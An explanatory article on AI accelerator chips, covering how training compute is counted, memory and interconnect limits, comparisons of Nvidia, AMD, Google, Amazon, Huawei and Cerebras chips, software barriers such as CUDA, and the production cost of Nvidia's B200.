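# AI accelerator types, the economics of owning them, and who can train frontier models

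## What an AI accelerator does and what a frontier training run needs

An AI accelerator is a computer chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks much faster than a general-purpose processor. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Technology companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres, first to train models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and then to run those models for users. One chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. A large training run needs so many chips at once that few companies can attempt one. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Whether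 a company could afford a large training run, or a government could stop one, depends first on how much arithmetic the run takes and how quickly chips can do it in practice.

### Matrix multiplication, FLOP and precision

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large rectangular tables called matrices. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, the chip multiplies these lists by the layer's matrices, which means multiplying each number in a list by a weight and adding up the products. When the chip processes thousands of tokens at once, their lists form a matrix, so it multiplies one matrix by another. No output of a single matrix multiplication depends on any other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute them in parallel.

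Training adds a correction step. After the model predicts the next token, the chip compares the prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The backward pass is also matrix multiplication and requires about twice as much of it as the forward pass.

This work is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A teraFLOP is a trillion FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second. Under the convention in Semiconductor Engineering's *One More Time*, a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations. Each weight therefore takes about 2 FLOP per token on the forward pass and 4 on the backward pass, so training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token,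 and then only those count. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which by this rule corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens of text.

A chip's speed also depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact, but the chip needs smaller circuits to multiply it and has less data to move. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision about doubles the speed. According to Epoch AI, developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower. A speed figure means little unless its precision is also given. The H100, the 2022 Nvidia chip that others are usually compared with, peaks at 989 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones. These are "dense" figures; Nvidia's datasheets also list figures twice as high, which apply only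 if half of the weights are zeros that the chip can skip.

### Memory and the links between chips

An accelerator's arithmetic units work on numbers fetched from memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips mounted right beside the processor, and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Dividing its peak 16-bit arithmetic rate by that bandwidth shows that the chip must perform about 295 operations per byte fetched to use its full arithmetic capacity.

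Training easily exceeds that threshold. Multiplying two square matrices of 8,192 rows each takes about 1.1 trillion operations on some 400 megabytes of data, or more than 2,700 operations per byte, because each number is used in thousands of multiplications. By contrast, when a model answers a single user, it writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read every weight the model uses and do only two operations with it, which comes to one operation per byte. An H100's arithmetic units would then be busy only about a third of one per cent of the time. Companies that serve models therefore use batching, so that one read of the weights serves many users at once; Tom's Hardware describes the effect in its account of a public benchmark for such workloads. Batch size is limited because every user's conversation also takes up memory.

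Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and arithmetic speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and 4.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth instead of 3.35. It serves one Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*. That is an investor's essay, and "up to" probably means the most favourable case. But more bandwidth should speed up serving, and the larger batches that the extra memory allows presumably explain why the gain exceeds the 1.4-fold increase in bandwidth. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory has been widening. Memory capacity and bandwidth have doubled about every four years, compared with every 2.3 years for arithmetic speed, according to a summary of Epoch AI's hardware research on the Longterm Wiki.

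No frontier model fits on one chip. Wing VC's essay estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits takes about 1,053 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. Training takes several times more, since the chips must also store corrections and some running averages for every weight. Developers therefore split the model and the data over thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange partial results many times a second, and a chip that finishes its share early must wait for the others' results, so chipmakers put a lot of effort into the links between chips. Nvidia's NVLink has seven times the bandwidth of PCIe 5.0, the ordinary connection inside a server. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises buyers to look at the whole system, because a chip with a high FLOP figure can still be slow if its memory or network limits it.

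### Peak speed, utilisation and the H100-equivalent

The speed on a datasheet is a theoretical peak, which a chip would reach only if every arithmetic unit had data on every clock cycle. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. A common assumption for large training runs is 40%. The rest is lost when chips wait for memory or for other chips, and when runs restart after hardware failures.

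Analysts convert chips of different kinds to H100-equivalents so that they can add them up. Epoch AI, whose databases supply most of the public figures, divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides its 16-bit peak by the H100's 8-bit peak. A chip as fast as the H100 at 16 bits but without an 8-bit mode would therefore count as half an H100, even for a developer who trains entirely at 16 bits. Elsewhere Epoch AI avoids this problem by multiplying peak operations per second by the number of bits.

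A more serious limit is that the conversion ignores memory, networking and software. Epoch AI describes it as approximate and as most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It can be badly off for serving users. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for the capacity to serve agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps), which accounts for memory and communication between chips. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, equals eight H200s on that index, although its lead on 8-bit peak is far smaller. The choice of measure also changes estimates of the industry's growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the year to mid-2026 the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times by 8-bit peak and 4.6 times by the new index. The new index is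 itself a model, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real system, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

### The reference run

With these quantities it is possible to say how much chip time a training run takes:

chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The reference run used here is 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. An H100 using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation performs 989 × 0.4, or about 396, teraFLOP per second. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that rate, and then by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours, gives about 350 million chip-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 146 days.

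The number of chip-hours is inversely proportional to utilisation, so the run takes 470 million at 30% utilisation and 280 million at 50%. Doing all of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve the chip-hours.

Epoch AI's own figure for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million H100-hours. It is consistent with the estimate of the run's total compute only if each chip averaged about 565 teraFLOP per second, or 57% of its 16-bit peak. That would be very good for a cluster of this size, though less surprising if xAI did part of the work at 8 bits. It is at least as likely that one of the inputs is wrong. Epoch AI worked from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it describes the company's statements as often vague. The 350 million figure is the more cautious estimate of what a buyer would need.

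A developer with fewer chips cannot simply compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but it argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and a rival who starts later on better hardware can finish first. Completing the reference run in nine months would take at least 53,000 H100s dedicated to it.

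The H100 is an old chip that few developers would choose for a new frontier run, but it is used here as a unit of measure. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s (*Trends in AI*). At 40% utilisation, the whole site would finish the reference run in about ten days.

### Training, experiments and serving

Those 350 million chip-hours cover only the final training run, which normally has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. The chips spend much of this second stage generating answers, as they do when serving a model, so utilisation is lower for the reasons above.

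Before a developer commits to a final run, its researchers use the same chips to test data mixtures, model designs and training recipes at a small scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called such tests essential before a long and costly run. After a model is released, it needs chips for inference, which means running the finished model for users, for as long as anyone uses it.

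The final training run takes only a small part of the computing power a frontier developer uses. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to the same source. A fleet that size supplies about 15 billion chip-hours a year, and the reference run would use about 2% of them. So a company that can afford only the final run is still far from able to compete at the frontier.

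### How much computing frontier models take

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. The best method is to calculate it from the numbers of weights and training tokens, if the developer has disclosed both. Another is to work backwards through the chip-hour formula from the number of chips and the length of the run. When neither is possible, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For models whose compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range ran up to a factor of 5. The table shows some of Epoch AI's estimates, with chip-hours calculated from each using the formula above, assuming H100s at 40% utilisation.

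| Model | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1×10^25 | hardware and duration | 15 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6×10^25 | test scores | 25 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8×10^25 | weights and tokens | 27 million |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5×10^26 | comparison with other models; "speculative" | 105 million |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6×10^26 | hardware and duration | 323 million |
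| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5×10^26 | scaled up from Grok 3 | 351 million |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after its release. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by the summer of 2026, but no developer has confirmed a run near that size.

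The companies have begun to publish a different quantity, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In December Anthropic's chief science officer published the corresponding curve for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss falls with better data and methods as well as with more compute, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, so nobody can derive a FLOP figure from these curves.

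The only substantial disclosure about training compute in 2026 suggests smaller runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more, which the word "most" allows. If McCandlish's statement is right, Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 looks high, and the reference run is at least five times the size of the runs behind many frontier models of 2026. On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million H100-hours, or 20,000 H100s running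 for 146 days. Many more organisations could assemble 20,000 of these old chips than 100,000.

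## The kinds of accelerator

The terms "GPU" and "custom chip", though often contrasted, classify accelerators by different properties. "GPU" describes how a chip does its arithmetic, which affects its speed and the software it can run. "Custom" describes whose data centres the chip was designed for, which affects whether a given developer can get it.

There are four main designs of AI accelerator. A GPU consists of many small programmable processors, each with attached circuits for matrix arithmetic; Nvidia and AMD make the best-known ones. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium use systolic arrays, large grids of arithmetic cells through which numbers move in step. Huawei's Ascend chips are closer to TPUs than to GPUs, since each core has one large matrix unit and a separate unit for other arithmetic. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes wafer-scale chips, each from a whole silicon wafer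 about the size of a dinner plate, which other makers would cut into dozens of chips. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) has circuits that its owner can rewire after manufacture. Microsoft used FPGAs to speed up Bing, but rewirable circuits take up more silicon and run more slowly than fixed ones, and FPGAs are not known to be used in frontier training.

The second classification, which cuts across the first, is by who can buy the chip. Merchant chips, such as those from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, are offered to any buyer. Microsoft and Meta design custom chips and keep them in house, and Epoch AI notes that they produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Some designers now sell their custom chips. *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google has begun selling TPUs outside its own cloud. Amazon seems to have followed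 in December, judging by the title of *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), which refers to Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs. Both companies had rented these chips out for years, but a rented TPU stays in a Google building under Google's control.

These labels apply to chips, not companies. Amazon designs Trainium, but the head of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that AWS already has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add 2 million more in two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

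### How a GPU multiplies two matrices

Suppose a chip has to multiply two square matrices, A and B, with 8,192 rows each. A GPU does it roughly like this:

1. The software divides the result into tiles, for instance 4,096 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, and hands them out to the chip's processors. Nvidia calls these streaming multiprocessors. The full Blackwell Ultra design has 160 of them, each with four matrix circuits called tensor cores, according to the hardware notes of the engineer Glenn Lockwood.
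2. For one tile, a multiprocessor needs 128 rows of A and 128 columns of B. It copies a thin slice of each from HBM into a small memory of its own.
3. A tensor core multiplies the two slices and adds the products to a running total for every number in the tile. One instruction sets off thousands of multiplications.
4. The multiprocessor goes on to the next pair of slices, which it has fetched in the meantime, until it has covered all 8,192 positions. Then it writes the finished tile back to HBM.

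With tiles of this size, each number fetched from HBM takes part in 128 multiplications instead of one. But the tensor core still has to read its inputs from local memory repeatedly, and at low precision moving a number can take more energy than multiplying it. Chipmakers therefore work hard to reduce these reads. Each multiprocessor in Blackwell Ultra has 256 kilobytes of memory reserved for its tensor cores, and two multiprocessors can share the inputs of one multiplication, as TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* explains. AMD says that in its newest GPU, the MI455X, a single memory read can supply several processors at once.

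A Blackwell Ultra multiprocessor also has 128 ordinary arithmetic units, which can run almost any program. They handle the steps between matrix multiplications, such as normalising a layer's outputs.

### How a systolic array does it

In a systolic array, each cell gets its inputs from the cell next to it rather than from memory. The smallest useful example has four cells in a square, and each cell holds one weight:

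w₁₁  w₁₂

w₂₁  w₂₂

Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, should produce the outputs y₁ = x₁w₁₁ + x₂w₂₁ and y₂ = x₁w₁₂ + x₂w₂₂. On the first clock cycle, x₁ enters the top-left cell, which computes x₁w₁₁, passes the product down and passes x₁ to the right. On the second cycle, x₂ enters the bottom-left cell, which adds x₂w₂₁ to the product arriving from above. The sum, y₁, leaves the array. Meanwhile, the top-right cell computes x₁w₁₂ and passes it down. On the third cycle, x₂ reaches the bottom-right cell, which completes y₂. The next pair of inputs follows one cycle behind, so once the array is full, every cell does useful work on every cycle.

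Google's first TPU had an array of 256 by 256 cells. Each cycle, the array takes in 256 numbers and does 65,536 multiplications, so it uses each number it reads from local memory 256 times. By comparison, a circuit that multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 and fetches both blocks from memory each time reads 512 numbers for 4,096 multiplications, or eight per number. With blocks of 128 by 128, it does 64 per number. GPU makers have moved towards larger blocks for this reason, and the gap between the two designs has narrowed. The array's cells also need no individual instructions, which leaves more silicon for arithmetic.

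The array wastes capacity when the work doesn't fit the grid. A matrix 300 numbers wide fills a 256-wide array once and then needs a second pass that uses only 44 columns, so about 41% of the capacity over the two passes is wasted. Small batches can waste even more. If new weights enter one row per cycle, replacing them takes 256 cycles, so with only 64 tokens to multiply by each set of weights, the cells are busy at most a quarter of the time. GPUs also waste capacity on awkward matrix shapes, but their software can choose among tile sizes.

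Everything other than matrix multiplication needs separate circuits. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) describe Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, which has a vector unit for steps such as normalisation and a "SparseCore" for irregular lookups. They write that Google rebalanced the vector unit so that the matrix unit spends less time waiting for it, which suggests that the waiting noticeably slowed earlier chips. If researchers invent a layer that suits none of these units, a GPU can run it on its ordinary arithmetic units straight away, while a TPU may run it slowly until Google changes the chip.

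### Racks, pods and optical clusters

Chipmakers connect a limited number of chips with very fast links, then connect these groups with a slower network. Nvidia's group is a rack of 72 GPUs. Every GPU connects to a set of switches, so it can reach any other GPU in the rack at full speed. The links are copper cables, about 5,000 in one rack, according to Lockwood. Fast signals fade after a couple of metres of copper, so it is hard to extend a group much beyond a rack. By Nvidia's figures, a GPU of the Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026, has 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth inside the rack and 0.45 outside it. AMD's Helios rack also holds 72 GPUs, with links based on Ethernet.

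Google instead connects each TPU directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid called a 3D torus, where the last chip in every row connects back to the first. This layout scales to very large groups, or pods (an 8t pod has 9,600 chips), but a message between distant chips has to pass through many others. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate the worst case for 1,024 chips arranged 8 × 8 × 16. Because each row closes into a ring, a message travels at most halfway around a ring in each dimension, which gives 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

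Long routes hardly matter when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, as in the training of a conventional model, but they matter a great deal for mixture-of-experts models. These models consist of many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token to only a few of them, which may be on any chip in the pod. Google therefore replaced the torus in the TPU 8i, its chip for serving and reinforcement learning, with a layout called Boardfly. Boardfly joins fully connected groups of boards through optical switches, so that any two of 1,024 chips are at most seven hops apart. Amazon also replaced the two-dimensional torus of its previous design with switches in Trainium3, which links up to 144 chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*.

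Google also says its wider network can connect more than 134,000 8t chips and its software can spread one training run over more than a million. It has not reported a run of that size.

Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 cabinets with optical fibre, which carries fast signals much further than copper. One 910C has about three quarters of an H100's 16-bit speed, but the 384 chips together reach roughly 300 petaFLOP (thousand teraFLOP) per second. The optical links need thousands of transceivers to turn electrical signals into light and back, and these draw power and fail more often than copper cables. Huawei has announced a successor with 8,192 chips, the Atlas 950, for late 2026.

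### Current chips compared

All speeds in the table are dense, but makers tend to advertise sparse ones. Nvidia's table for the Blackwell Ultra rack gives a sparse 8-bit speed, so the figure here is half of that, divided by the rack's 72 chips. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 petaFLOP per second at 4 bits, is also sparse, although a pre-launch comparison in Tom's Hardware treated it as dense. The MI455X row comes from AMD's specifications, and ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) confirms that its 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are dense. The H100, TPU v7, Huawei and Cerebras rows give the companies' published figures. Huawei announced its figures in September 2025 for a chip due in late 2026, so they may have changed.

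| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 4-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Rated power (W) | Chips per linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022, for comparison) | 2.0 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 5.0 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 1,400 | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | not stated | 72 |
| AMD MI455X (MI450 generation) | 20.1 | 40.3 | 432 | 23.3 | not stated | 72 |
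| Google TPU v7 | 4.6 | none | 192 | 7.4 | not stated | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | not stated | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | not stated | 9,600 |
| Google TPU 8i | not stated | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | not stated | 1,152 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 | not stated | 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | not stated | 8,192 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | no dense figure | none | 44 | 21,000 | about 23,000 (whole system) | up to 2,048 |

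Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP per second at 16 bits, but the table leaves this figure out because it appears to count calculations with zeros that the chip skips. For the TPU 8i, the table follows Google's engineers, who give the speed as a 4-bit figure. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the same speed as an 8-bit figure.

Makers increasingly sell whole racks and say little about how much power a single chip draws. Nvidia's table omits the figure for Blackwell Ultra, so the 1,400 watts comes from Lockwood and from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. ServeTheHome reports that the MI455X is thought to draw more than 2,000 watts, given that a full rack draws more than 245,000. The Tom's Hardware comparison listed 1,800 watts for Rubin before launch, but Nvidia may well have changed that figure.

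At these speeds, if a developer did all the arithmetic at 8 bits and 40% utilisation, the reference run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 175 million chip-hours on H100s, 138 million on Trainium3, 75 million on TPU v7, 69 million on Blackwell Ultra, 20 million on Rubin and 17 million on the MI455X. The figures for Rubin and the MI455X are probably too low. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became almost nine times as fast but memory bandwidth grew less than sixfold, so it will be harder to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy. Precision matters even more. At 16 bits Rubin runs at only 4 petaFLOP per second, four times the H100's speed, so a developer who does not trust 8-bit numbers for the whole run gets less than half of the gain.

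The MI455X has 2.9 times the bandwidth of AMD's previous chip. It is twice as fast at 16-bit arithmetic and four times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, which matters more for new models. ServeTheHome's claim of an unusual rise in bandwidth per operation is therefore true at 16 bits but not at 8.

The last column is not a ranking, because "linked" covers different kinds of connection. Every chip can reach every other at full speed in a group of 72 GPUs behind switches, but not in a torus of 9,600 TPUs.

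### Which kinds have trained frontier models

Nvidia's GPUs have the longest record in training frontier models. Meta reports in its technical paper on Llama 3.1 405B that it used up to 16,000 H100s, and xAI has described the Nvidia cluster in Memphis on which it trained Grok 3. Both accounts come from the developers themselves, but they include enough detail about the hardware for outsiders to check whether the numbers are consistent.

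For TPUs, the main evidence is also the developer's own statement. Google's *TorchTPU*, a post on its developer blog, states that TPUs are used to both train and serve Gemini. The post gives no details about any particular training run, but there is little reason to doubt the claim. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, and it would be strange for Google to own that many and train Gemini on other chips.

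The evidence that Trainium has trained frontier models is good but less specific. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon used the first generation for simple internal models, such as credit card fraud detection, and Trainium2 was the first aimed at training large language models. Anthropic has since called Amazon its primary training partner, and says it uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. It has therefore very probably used Trainium for a large part of the training of some Claude models, but it has not said which. The chief executive of the start-up Odyssey said at an Amazon event that the company had trained its newest world model on Trainium3 (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target*, 2026). A world model simulates physical surroundings, so this is only weak evidence about frontier language models.

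Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows Ascend clusters can train large models, although Pangu was not among the most capable models of its time. AMD markets the MI455X as suitable for training frontier models, but there is little public evidence that anyone has trained one on AMD chips.

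Wafer-scale chips have trained only much smaller models. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Cerebras released a family of language models trained on its own machines. The largest had 13 billion weights and took about 2×10^22 FLOP to train, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The reason is mostly memory. Cerebras uses SRAM, which sits on the chip among the arithmetic circuits. It is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM, so even a whole wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. Training with the usual methods requires around 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself, its correction and the running averages. For Llama 3.1 405B that comes to about 6.5 terabytes, or the memory of nearly 150 wafers. Cerebras machines can still train large models by keeping the weights in separate memory cabinets and streaming them to the wafer layer by layer. But HBM is already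 fast enough for training, so a developer would be paying for bandwidth it could not use.

When a model is serving users, memory bandwidth limits how fast they get an answer. In December 2026 AWS introduced the Trainium3SR, which has no HBM. Ordinary Trainium3 chips process the user's prompt, and the new chips then generate the answer using 512 gigabytes of SRAM per system. According to Amazon's figures in Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), this raises the output of Ergo, one of Amazon's own models, from over 400 tokens a second to as many as 2,200. But if Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, as Head Topics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* states, it needs 550 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and would not fit in one system.

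Nvidia has made the same division. It sells racks of Groq 3 chips, based on technology from the start-up Groq, to speed up serving alongside its Rubin GPUs. *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, from Tom's Hardware, calls the Rubin GPUs the workhorse for both training and inference.

Chips designed for serving may still do much of the computation used to develop a frontier model, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers. Google designed the TPU 8i for this as well as for serving users. As a developer spends a larger share of its compute on reinforcement learning, it becomes less useful to identify one type of chip as the one that trained the model.

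### The software barrier

A chip with specifications as good as Nvidia's may still be hard to use. Nvidia released CUDA, a programming system for GPUs, in 2007. CUDA comes with large libraries of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that Meta created, and PyTorch calls CUDA kernels when it runs on an Nvidia GPU. These kernels do not run on other companies' chips. AMD has a similar system called ROCm, and Amazon has one called Neuron. Google has XLA, a compiler that takes in a whole model and plans what each unit of the chip will do before the model runs. Google's researchers usually use XLA through JAX, a framework that competes with PyTorch.

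To port a model to another kind of chip, engineers first have to get the framework code to run, then replace the kernels that the model's speed depends on. They also have to reconsider how to divide the model between chips, because a split that suits 72 GPUs connected by switches may be slow on a torus. Then they must check the results, since chips round numbers differently and a small discrepancy can spoil a training run weeks later.

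AWS states that existing PyTorch and JAX code runs on Trainium3 without changes. Even if so, that covers only the first of these jobs. *Optimizing Ling-2.6-1T on TPU with SGLang-JAX* (2026) describes an example of the second. It comes from LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. LMSYS already had a trillion-weight mixture-of-experts model running on TPU v7. Its engineers found by measurement that the chips lost most time in the expert layers, where they scatter tokens to the experts and gather the outputs. They wrote one new kernel that moves this data while the chip is computing, which cut the time for this part of reading a prompt from 5.16 to 2.42 milliseconds.

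After this work, 16 TPUs generated between 1.29 and 1.77 times as many tokens as 16 of Nvidia's H200s. The TPUs performed about as well as expected from their hardware, since a TPU v7 has about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth of an H200, and bandwidth usually limits this kind of workload. But reaching this performance on one model took specialists in TPU programming.

The JAX version of SGLang also requires its maintainers to keep up a second codebase that drifts away from the original, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. To address this, Google and Meta have been working on TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch run directly on TPUs. *TorchTPU*, a joint talk by van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), called fleets of mixed chips "the new standard". With TorchTPU, developers can reuse model code and the software that schedules users' requests, but they still need kernels specific to the TPU,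 according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis reported that, as of September 2026, the two leading open-source serving programs supported new models from the day of release on Nvidia's chips and, passably, on AMD's, but not yet on TPUs.

All of this concerns serving, which companies publish far more about than training. The trading firm Jump Trading is one of the few outside users to have talked about training on TPUs. Its chief technology officer told Bloomberg, in the article that The Straits Times republished, that the firm tried TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract. It still trains mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, although a "vocal minority" of its staff really like TPUs for their tasks.

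The barrier probably matters less to large buyers than to small ones. A frontier developer spends most of its computing power on a few very large models, so it can afford to pay a team to rewrite kernels for months. For a small laboratory with many short-lived experiments, the same work could easily cost more than it saves, even though TPUs are about 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs, according to an analyst quoted in the same article.

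### Hard cases

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using TPUs to serve AI models in production. A TPU in a Meta building is still a systolic-array chip. It is also still Google's custom chip, though now sold to others, because Google developed it mainly for its own data centres and found outside buyers later. Google plans to offer a variant of the 8t for government agencies and regulated companies in 2027. If it comes to design TPUs mainly for customers like these, "merchant chip" will be the better description.

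The other awkward case is a graphics processing unit (GPU) with little or no ability to draw graphics. Only a small part of Nvidia's H100 can still draw them, and AMD's specifications for the MI455X list no support for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics programs. Both are GPUs under the definition used here, which depends on the many programmable processors and not on what people do with them. Groq 3 is a merchant chip from the largest maker of GPUs, but it is not a GPU. An export rule that applied only to "GPUs" would cover the MI455X but not Groq 3 or any TPU or Trainium.

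## What a chip costs to make and what buyers pay

Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, costs about $6,400 to produce, and buyers have reportedly paid $30,000 to $40,000 for one. The production cost limits how far a seller could cut the price. To compare chips of different speeds, a buyer needs the price per unit of computation. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so its selling price works out at $13,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent.

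### What goes into a B200

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the best public estimate of production cost. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It buys processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by other companies. It buys high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from memory makers. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory on one base using CoWoS, its version of a step called advanced packaging.

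Epoch AI's inputs are enough for a rough estimate of the die cost. A B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres each. About 64 such dies fit on a 12-inch wafer, which costs an estimated $17,000. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and a pair costs about $900. The B200's 192 gigabytes of memory, at $15 per gigabyte, cost about $2,900.

Testing adds to the cost mainly because some chips fail. A faulty die costs a few hundred dollars if the manufacturer finds it before packaging, but if the finished package fails, the manufacturer loses both dies and all the memory. Epoch AI assumes between 65% and 95% of packages pass. The table uses the midpoint, 80%, and counts whatever is left of the $6,400 as auxiliary parts.

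| Part of a B200 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| HBM | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $950 | 15% |
| Power parts, board, final assembly and testing | $550 | 9% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The packaging figures are the weakest. Epoch AI had no price for packaging a B200, so it estimated Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging revenue and divided that by the number of Blackwell chips shipped. The pass rate matters even more, since failed packages add about $200 to the cost of each good chip at a 95% pass rate and about $2,000 at 65%.

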